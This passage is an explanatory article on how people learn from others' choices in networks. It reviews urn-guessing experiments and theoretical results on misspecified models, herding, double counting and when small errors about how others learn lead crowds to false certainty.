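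Yet averaging was consistent with more of the individual guesses than Bayes' rule was. Grimm and Mengel report that each rule correctly predicted only 25 to 30 percent of the opinions that groups settled on.

They found that a modified averaging rule fit better. In this rule, the weight a person gives her own last guess rises with her clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among her neighbours who are linked to each other. In the seven-person example, Ben's only two neighbours see each other, so his coefficient is 1. Ada has fifteen pairs of neighbours, of whom three are linked, so hers is 0.2. Under this rule, Ben relies more on himself than an ordinary averager would, which is sensible because Cleo and Ada have been watching each other and their guesses overlap. But he also gives Cleo and Ada equal weight, although Ada sees far more people's guesses.

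People who follow this rule seem to understand that linked neighbours repeat each other's information, which fully naive people overlook. They correct for this repetition crudely, without working out which evidence overlaps.

### Passing on names along with the news

Participants in these experiments could see their neighbours' guesses but not the reasons for them. In conversation, Ben can tell Dan that Ada drew a white ball. If Cleo later says the same, Dan knows she means the same ball. He can avoid counting it twice without assuming anything about how Ben and Cleo update, because they tell him the evidence itself rather than their conclusions.

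In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) looked for this kind of tagging among 789 students at an American university. Over four days in 2006, the students tried to answer three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. Each student got a suggested answer to every question, and these suggestions were right 57.5 percent of the time. Students could talk to anyone, and those who got all three answers right won cinema tickets. Whenever students logged in to update their answers, they reported whom they had talked to.

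Talking helped students answer correctly. Among those with at least one reported conversation, 57 percent of the suggested answers were right, and 67 percent of the final answers were. A conversation partner's suggestion had about 40 percent as much influence as a student's own, and the suggestion of that partner's partner had about 11 percent as much. Suggestions from further away had no detectable effect.

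If students double-counted, a suggestion should have had more influence when it could reach them by several routes. The next table shows its influence relative to that of a student's own suggestion. The "tagged" and "double-counted" columns are rough calculations from the first row, which implies that people passed on what they had heard roughly one time in five.

| Extra routes | Partner, actual | Tagged | Double-counted | Partner's partner, actual | Tagged | Double-counted |
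|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 3 or more | 0.38 | 0.42 | at least 0.65 | 0.34 | at least 0.23 | at least 0.31 |

Both theories predict that a partner's partner has more influence when there are more routes, because extra routes make the news more likely to arrive at all. Only the results for direct partners can distinguish the theories, and among those only the last row clearly favours tagging. Mobius and colleagues also fitted a model to every decision, with a parameter that runs from 0 for perfect tagging to 1 for full double counting, and estimated it to be very close to 0. They didn't observe what the students said to one another, so they inferred the tagging from these patterns.

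They suggest that double counting is a greater risk when people hear a lot about a topic, because it is then hard to keep track of who said what first. If so, people would make the largest errors on the subjects they discuss most.

### Eighteen people on a screen

*Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, which is also one of the largest. Groups of eighteen students played 410 games on seven networks, with signals that were right 70 percent of the time. One network is a larger version of Ada's, with one person who sees everybody and small groups around her.

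Even in round 2, where Bayesian updating and averaging imply the same guess, participants often guessed differently. Those whose first guess matched the majority they could see nearly always kept it, but those in the minority switched in only 35 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the network. An average error rate doesn't show this pattern, so the errors behind the 13 percent rate in Karnataka and Mexico City may not have been random either.

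Agranov and colleagues then took 462 third-round decisions by people whose first two guesses had fitted both rules:

| Averaging says | Bayes' rule says | Participants who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 2% |
| Switch | Stay | 5% |
| Stay | Switch | 33% |
| Switch | Switch | 42% |

A Bayesian reason to switch had a large effect on whether people switched, and an averaging reason had very little, the opposite of the pattern among the villagers in Karnataka. But most people didn't switch even when both rules implied that they should. No mixture of Bayesians and averagers can explain that, and the rule proposed by Grimm and Mengel can't either. Under their rule, a person in the middle of a star, whose neighbours have no links to each other, should switch more readily than someone in a network where everybody sees everybody. But among people in the minority, 48 percent of those in the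 middle of a star switched, compared with 62 percent of those in a network where everybody sees everybody.

The results may also depend on the network. According to Agranov and colleagues, a 2023 experiment by Choi and others with groups of forty found that averaging fitted the data much better than Bayes' rule did. But that experiment mostly compared outcomes for whole groups, and different individual rules can produce similar group outcomes.

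### One guess, several beliefs

In the earlier example, Eve guesses urn 2 in all three rounds if she is an averager. She would make the same guesses if she never changed her mind. She would also make them if she were a Bayesian who thought that Ada guessed at random, because her own white ball and Dan's black one would cancel out, leaving her no reason to change her guess. She would do the same if she trusted Ada completely but failed to notice that Ada's second guess reflects everybody's ball. An experimenter who sees only Eve's guesses would count her as an averager in all four cases, though her beliefs about others' updating differ in each.

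One way to separate these cases is to change what people have reason to believe about a neighbour without changing the guesses that averaging would produce. Agranov and colleagues did this in six further sessions on a network where one central person sees everybody, half of the others see one another, and the rest see only her. They gave the central person no ball and told everyone so. An averager would give her guesses the same weight as before, but someone who had worried that she was relying too heavily on her own ball would now trust her more.

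Among participants who disagreed with the central person after round 2, those who saw only her copied her about 15 percentage points more often than in the original sessions, although this difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Those who also saw others, most of whom sided with her, copied her 34 points more often. Those with a local majority on their side showed no change. So at least some people form a view of how a neighbour handles evidence and act on that view.

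That view was too pessimistic. In the original sessions, the central person did often stick with the colour of her own ball, keeping her guess about 45 percent of the time when most others had drawn the other colour. But Agranov and colleagues calculate that copying her was still the best choice in nearly every case. When someone sees only her and disagrees with her, their two balls cancel out. Even if she is stubborn, she is more likely to keep her guess when most of the other balls support it, so her second guess gives some information about them. More than half of the participants in this position ignored it.

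## What happens in the long run if people slightly misjudge how others learn?

The experiments so far suggest that some people distrust others too much, while some overlook that the people they watch have been copying. These errors might fade or build up as people see more choices. Theorists study this with crowds that apply Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong model of other people. The outcome depends mostly on whether some people keep acting on their own evidence. If enough of them do, the crowd finds the truth despite small errors, but if nobody does, a tiny error can make everyone certain of something false.

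### The state that fits best

Suppose the computer has picked urn 1 and balls have an accuracy of 0.75, so 75 percent of draws are black. Thirty percent of people see only their own ball and follow it. The rest, the observers, also see all the earlier guesses. If many early guesses happen to be wrong, the observers become nearly certain of urn 2 and guess it whatever ball they draw. Then only the people who follow their own ball ever guess urn 1, and only when that ball is black, so urn 1 gets 0.3 × 0.75 = 22.5 percent of the guesses.

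Observers' conclusions from this share depend on how many people they think follow their own ball. If they think 60 percent do, they expect 45 percent of guesses to be for urn 1 if it is the right urn and 15 percent if it is not. The actual share is closer to 15 percent, so they become even surer of urn 2.

The right measure of closeness is relative entropy. If a share q of guesses favour urn 1 and a state predicts a share r, then

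relative entropy = q log(q/r) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − r))

This is zero when the prediction is exactly right. In the example it is 0.110 for urn 1 and 0.020 for urn 2. The average guess moves the observers' log-odds towards urn 2 by the difference, 0.09. One white ball moves them by 1.1, so about twelve guesses have the same effect.

Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian with a misspecified model comes to believe in the state whose predictions are closest to the evidence, as measured by relative entropy, if her beliefs don't affect that evidence. In a crowd, beliefs do affect the evidence, because people learn from each other's guesses, and those guesses depend on what people already believe. A crowd can therefore stay certain of an urn only if the guesses people make when certain of it fit that urn better than the other one.

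### Misjudging how many people are copying

*Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) analyses a line of this kind, in which all observers hold the same wrong belief about what share of people see only a private signal. The next table applies the test to three such beliefs. The true share is still 30 percent, and urn 1 is still the right answer.

| Share that observers think follow their own ball | Guesses for urn 1 they expect when sure of urn 2 (actual: 22.5%) | Guesses for urn 2 they expect when sure of urn 1 (actual: 7.5%) | Long run |
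|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% if urn 1, 2.5% if urn 2 | 2.5% if urn 1, 7.5% if urn 2 | Never settle |
| 30% | 22.5% if urn 1, 7.5% if urn 2 | 7.5% if urn 1, 22.5% if urn 2 | Certain and right |
| 60% | 45% if urn 1, 15% if urn 2 | 15% if urn 1, 45% if urn 2 | Certain, sometimes wrong |

Observers who say 60 percent mistake much of the copying around them for independent evidence, so whichever urn they become certain of seems to fit what they see.

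Observers who say 10 percent make the opposite mistake. They attribute nearly all the guesses that agree with the crowd to copying, and treat each dissenting guess as rare and valuable evidence. When they are nearly sure of urn 1, they see three times as many dissenters as they expected and start to doubt it. When they are nearly sure of urn 2, they see even more dissenters and start to doubt that too. Their beliefs keep shifting between the two urns forever, although the evidence would be enough to identify the right one.

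Bohren proved that observers always learn the truth if their estimate of the share of people who follow their own ball falls within a range around the true share. In this example, the range runs from about 16 to 48 percent, so observers can misjudge the share by a good deal and still learn the truth. If more than two thirds of people follow their own ball, observers can't stay certain of something false, even if they think everybody follows their own ball.

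The right remedy depends on which error people make. Bohren's example is parents who see how many others refuse to vaccinate their children. If they mistake copying for independent judgement, each refusal they see hardens their view, so a health authority should publish its evidence early and frequently. If they attribute too much to copying, the authority must keep publishing indefinitely, because parents will keep abandoning the right choice even after they have converged on it.

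Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to mistake copying for independent judgement. Bohren cites an experiment by Ziegelmeyer and others in which an expert with a more accurate signal joined a line of participants who had all made the same guess. The expert should always have followed her own signal. When it contradicted the line, experts followed it 65 percent of the time after two identical guesses, but only 15 percent after five or more. Stated beliefs also changed roughly as they would have if every guess had revealed a new signal.

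In the model, observers never correct their estimate of how many people copy. Observers who think 60 percent copy and are sure of urn 2 expect 15 percent of guesses to go to urn 1, but they see 22.5 percent. Over a long line, a careful observer would notice the mismatch and might revise that estimate instead of becoming surer about the urn. Bohren rules this out because nobody ever finds out what earlier people had seen, though a 2012 version of the work also lets observers learn the share of people who copy from the guesses.

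### Crowds with several wrong models

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, allow people in the same crowd to be wrong in different ways. Each person has a type, which consists of her preferences, her way of reading signals, and her view of how common each type is among other people. A belief about others' updating is therefore a belief about which types other people have. She may believe in types that don't exist, for example by thinking that half the crowd overreacts to every ball, with an exponent of c = 2 in Grether's rule, when in fact everyone is Bayesian. Each type she imagines also has a view of other people, so the model includes her beliefs about what others believe about each other.

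Bohren and Hauser proved that, with two states, a crowd whose members have nearly correct models always learns the truth. The proof assumes that people agree on which signals and choices favour which state, that some people always act on their own signals, and that everyone else knows such people exist.

An example from Bohren and Hauser shows how much rung B, the belief that others apply Bayes' rule to their signals, can matter. Some people slant every signal towards the same state. Others read their own signals correctly but don't realise that anyone slants theirs. In the long run, both groups hold the same beliefs. If enough people are strongly biased, the unbiased ones also become certain of the state the biased ones favour when it is false, even though their only mistake is about other people. In the case plotted in the paper, where one person in ten acts on private signals alone, everybody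 learns the truth if at least four fifths of people are unbiased, however strong the others' bias.

Groups can also disagree forever while watching the same choices if people reason at different levels. Level-1 people follow their own ball, level-2 people think everyone else is at level 1, and level-3 people think nearly everyone else is at level 2. If most people are at level 1, those at level 2 are nearly right about others and correctly learn that it is urn 1. A level-3 person expects level-2 people to guess urn 1 by now whatever they draw, so she learns almost nothing from guesses for urn 1. But she thinks a guess for urn 2 must come from one of the few people who follow their own ball, so these guesses eventually make her wrongly certain of urn 2.

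If level 2 is the most common, either group may be the one that is right. If level 3 is the most common, neither group settles. Whichever level is most common, the two groups do not agree in the long run. Bohren and Hauser note that Penczynski's experimental estimate of how common the levels are falls in the range where either group may be right. But their result again depends on people ignoring surprises. If nearly everyone follows their own ball, about a quarter of the guesses will be for urn 2, but a level-3 person expects almost none.

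Less extreme differences do not cause lasting disagreement. If all observers overestimate how many people follow their own ball, but by different amounts, they all end up certain of the same urn. These differences can even help, because observers with smaller errors are less likely to herd on the wrong urn, and their guesses help the others.

### When a tiny error is enough

By contrast, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, present a model in which an arbitrarily small error about other people can make everyone certain of the same falsehood, whatever the truth is.

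In one model, a large population tries to learn something that varies continuously, such as the quality of a product. Each person gets one private signal at the start. In every later period she meets a random person and sees which of two actions he takes, for instance whether he recommends the product. His action depends on his tastes as well as his beliefs. If people know how tastes are distributed, they all learn the exact quality.

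One of their applications is fake recommendations. Suppose quality can be anything from 10 to 90 percent, and this figure is also the share of genuine customers who would recommend the product if they knew its quality. Two percent of the population are fakes who always recommend it, but everybody thinks that only 1 percent are. Suppose people start out correctly believing that quality is 50 percent. The share who recommend the product is then

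0.02 + 0.98 × 0.50 = 51 percent

People allow for 1 percent of fakes and conclude that quality is (0.51 − 0.01)/0.99 = 50.5 percent. More of them now recommend it, which raises the next estimate a little. The estimates keep rising until everybody is certain that quality is 90 percent, the highest value possible. They would become certain of this even if the true quality were 10 percent.

Frick and colleagues describe this process as decoupled from the truth. People's own signals affect where it starts, but after that people learn only from one another's behaviour, which depends on their beliefs and no longer on the product.

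People who underestimate how much tastes vary all come to believe that quality is at the same middling level, while those who overestimate it end up believing that quality is at one extreme or the other. Only particular errors make the long-run belief completely independent of the true quality. More generally, if the true distribution of tastes and the one people assume are smooth enough, people can end up with only a limited number of beliefs, each of which results from a whole range of true qualities.

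Bohren's observers could discover their mistake by counting guesses, but these people mostly can't, because the behaviour they see is exactly what they expect unless their belief ends up at the top or bottom of the range. Even at the top, the difference is small in the fakes example, where they expect 90.1 percent of people to recommend the product and see 90.2 percent.

Besides errors about others' tastes, Frick and colleagues consider errors about how others learn. Suppose some people know the true distribution of tastes and the rest are slightly wrong about it. If the well-informed people also know how many others are wrong, they learn the truth, and their behaviour keeps the others' beliefs close to it. But if they misjudge that number even slightly, the whole population can become certain of an arbitrary falsehood. This can happen even when only a tiny minority is wrong about tastes.

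The damage may take a long time, though. In the fakes example, if people were wrong about the share of fakes by a full point and could see the whole population's choices in every period, the belief would take about 160 periods to climb from 50 to 90 percent. With an error of a tenth of a point, it would take about 1,600. Over any fixed number of periods, a small enough error does little harm.

### Why the results conflict

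Part of the explanation is that Bohren and Hauser allow only two states, whereas quality in the model of Frick and colleagues can take any value. Suppose quality could only be 10, 20, 30 percent and so on. People who believe quality is 50 percent expect 50.5 percent recommendations and see 51 percent. The next possible quality, 60 percent, would imply 60.4 percent recommendations, which fits much worse, so they keep believing it is 50. If quality came in steps of half a percentage point, their estimate would rise until it reached about 75 percent.

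Frick and colleagues proved that, in their model, small enough errors do no harm when the number of possible states is finite, but the threshold for "small enough" shrinks towards zero as the number of states grows. They suggest that a central bank might therefore do better to announce its findings vaguely, so that people have fewer possibilities to tell apart.

Frick and colleagues report that when people can see everyone's choices, as when they choose one after another, tiny errors about how others learn can mislead them even if the number of states is finite. This can happen because, once people are nearly certain, a new choice reflects what everybody already believes and adds almost no information.

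In the models of Bohren and of Bohren and Hauser, people who always act on their own signals protect long-run beliefs from small errors. Their choices continue to depend on the true state, however certain everyone else has become. In the model of Frick and colleagues, private signals that arrive in every period also keep long-run beliefs close to the truth if errors are small. *Strategic Observational Learning* (2022) likewise attributes the robustness result to the absence of decoupled learning.

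The theorems are therefore compatible, but they leave open how much new evidence is enough. The next table uses the urn example to give an idea, showing which beliefs about the share of people who follow their own ball lead observers to the truth.

| Actual share who follow their own ball | Beliefs about that share that lead to the truth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27% to 78% |
| 30% | 16% to 48% |
| 10% | 5.5% to 16% |
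| 1% | 0.55% to 1.65% |

If half the crowd supplies new evidence, observers can misjudge that share by more than 20 percentage points without a false certainty lasting. An error of one point is enough for it to last if only one person in a hundred supplies new evidence. Bohren and Hauser are therefore right that some errors are small enough to be harmless, and Frick and colleagues are right that this harmless size can be too small to count on. But the effect of such a small error builds slowly. If the true share is 1 percent and observers think it is 2, about 600 guesses are needed to move them as far towards the wrong urn as a single ball would.

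Bohren and Hauser reply that whether learning is robust depends on the details of the setting, which the people who design it may be able to change. By their test, learning is robust if the truth fits what people observe strictly better than the alternative does, even when everyone is nearly certain of the truth. If people's choices no longer carry information by then, both states fit equally well, and a small error can make the false one fit better.

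A later paper, *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (2023), also by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, provides general methods for working out where beliefs settle when they lack the martingale property. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) shows that a small error can cause a sudden change in long-run beliefs even when a single person learns alone from data that always depend on the truth. When several explanations fit her data equally well, the one she comes to believe depends on how well each still fits if its details are slightly off, and a small error can change how the explanations rank.

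Another response is to model learning differently. In *Granular DeGroot Dynamics*, people follow a variant of averaging in which they tolerate a gap between their own opinion and their neighbours' average. They still get approximately the right answer if they make systematic errors, as long as these are slightly smaller than that gap. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) studies networks in which people receive a new signal every period and share their misinterpretations, whereas most earlier work keeps each person's wrong model fixed.

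### Do distrust and double counting cancel out?

Çelen and colleagues estimate that people exaggerate others' mistakes, and people also seem to overlook how much evidence others have in common. These errors have opposite effects, so they might cancel out.

They can, if the discount happens to match the amount of repetition. Suppose people state their log-odds in turn, and each hears the last k speakers and gives every statement a weight of w:

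own statement = own signal + w × sum of the last k statements

As with the log-linear rules for networks, the total weight, k × w, has to be exactly 1 for the crowd to learn the truth, and a higher total can make it certain of a falsehood. Participants in Dasaratha and He's study of attention underrated others' accuracy so much that they gave each guess about half its proper weight. At that weight, the total would be about 1 for people who hear two speakers, but about 5 for people who hear ten. Repetition increases with the number of speakers while distrust of each one stays the same, so distrust can offset double counting in a small group but not in a large one.

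Distrust helps less when people only name an urn. The observers in the earlier example think that 60 percent of people follow their own ball, when only 30 percent do. If they also think that such a person is right 60 percent of the time instead of 75, they give less weight to guesses for both urns. The average guess then still moves them towards the wrong urn, but less than half as far, so the crowd goes wrong more slowly. Distrust even allows a false certainty to last at slightly smaller errors about copying. It can last once observers think that about 45 percent of people follow their own ball, instead of 48 percent without distrust.

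Expecting everyone to make mistakes can make things worse. Suppose observers know that 30 percent of people follow their own ball, but think that everyone accidentally picks the wrong urn 15 percent of the time, when in fact nobody does. Once observers are sure of urn 2, they expect 31 percent of guesses to be for urn 1 if urn 1 is right, and 20 percent if urn 2 is. Urn 1 is right, but it gets only 22.5 percent of the guesses. That is closer to 20, so observers stay sure of urn 2 and conclude that most of the dissenters picked urn 1 by accident. Here, overestimating others' mistakes is enough by itself to sustain a false belief, and underrating shared evidence would strengthen it.

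Distrust helps when it leads people to act on their own evidence, because later people can then learn from them. If observers think that 60 percent of people follow their own ball, they can stay certain of something false when 30 percent really do, but not when 40 percent do. Arieli and colleagues found a similar benefit in a line where everyone slightly underrates the quality of others' information. According to *Learning about informativeness* (2024), on average only finitely many people in such an endless line choose wrongly. Arieli and colleagues also found that underrating others too much is harmful, and so is overrating them.

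Opposite errors are less likely to cancel out when different people make them. Bohren and Hauser note that if some people overestimate how much others copy and some underestimate it, learning can fail even when the average estimate is about right. Frick and colleagues found that even when people's views of others are correct on average, their own beliefs can end up badly wrong on average.
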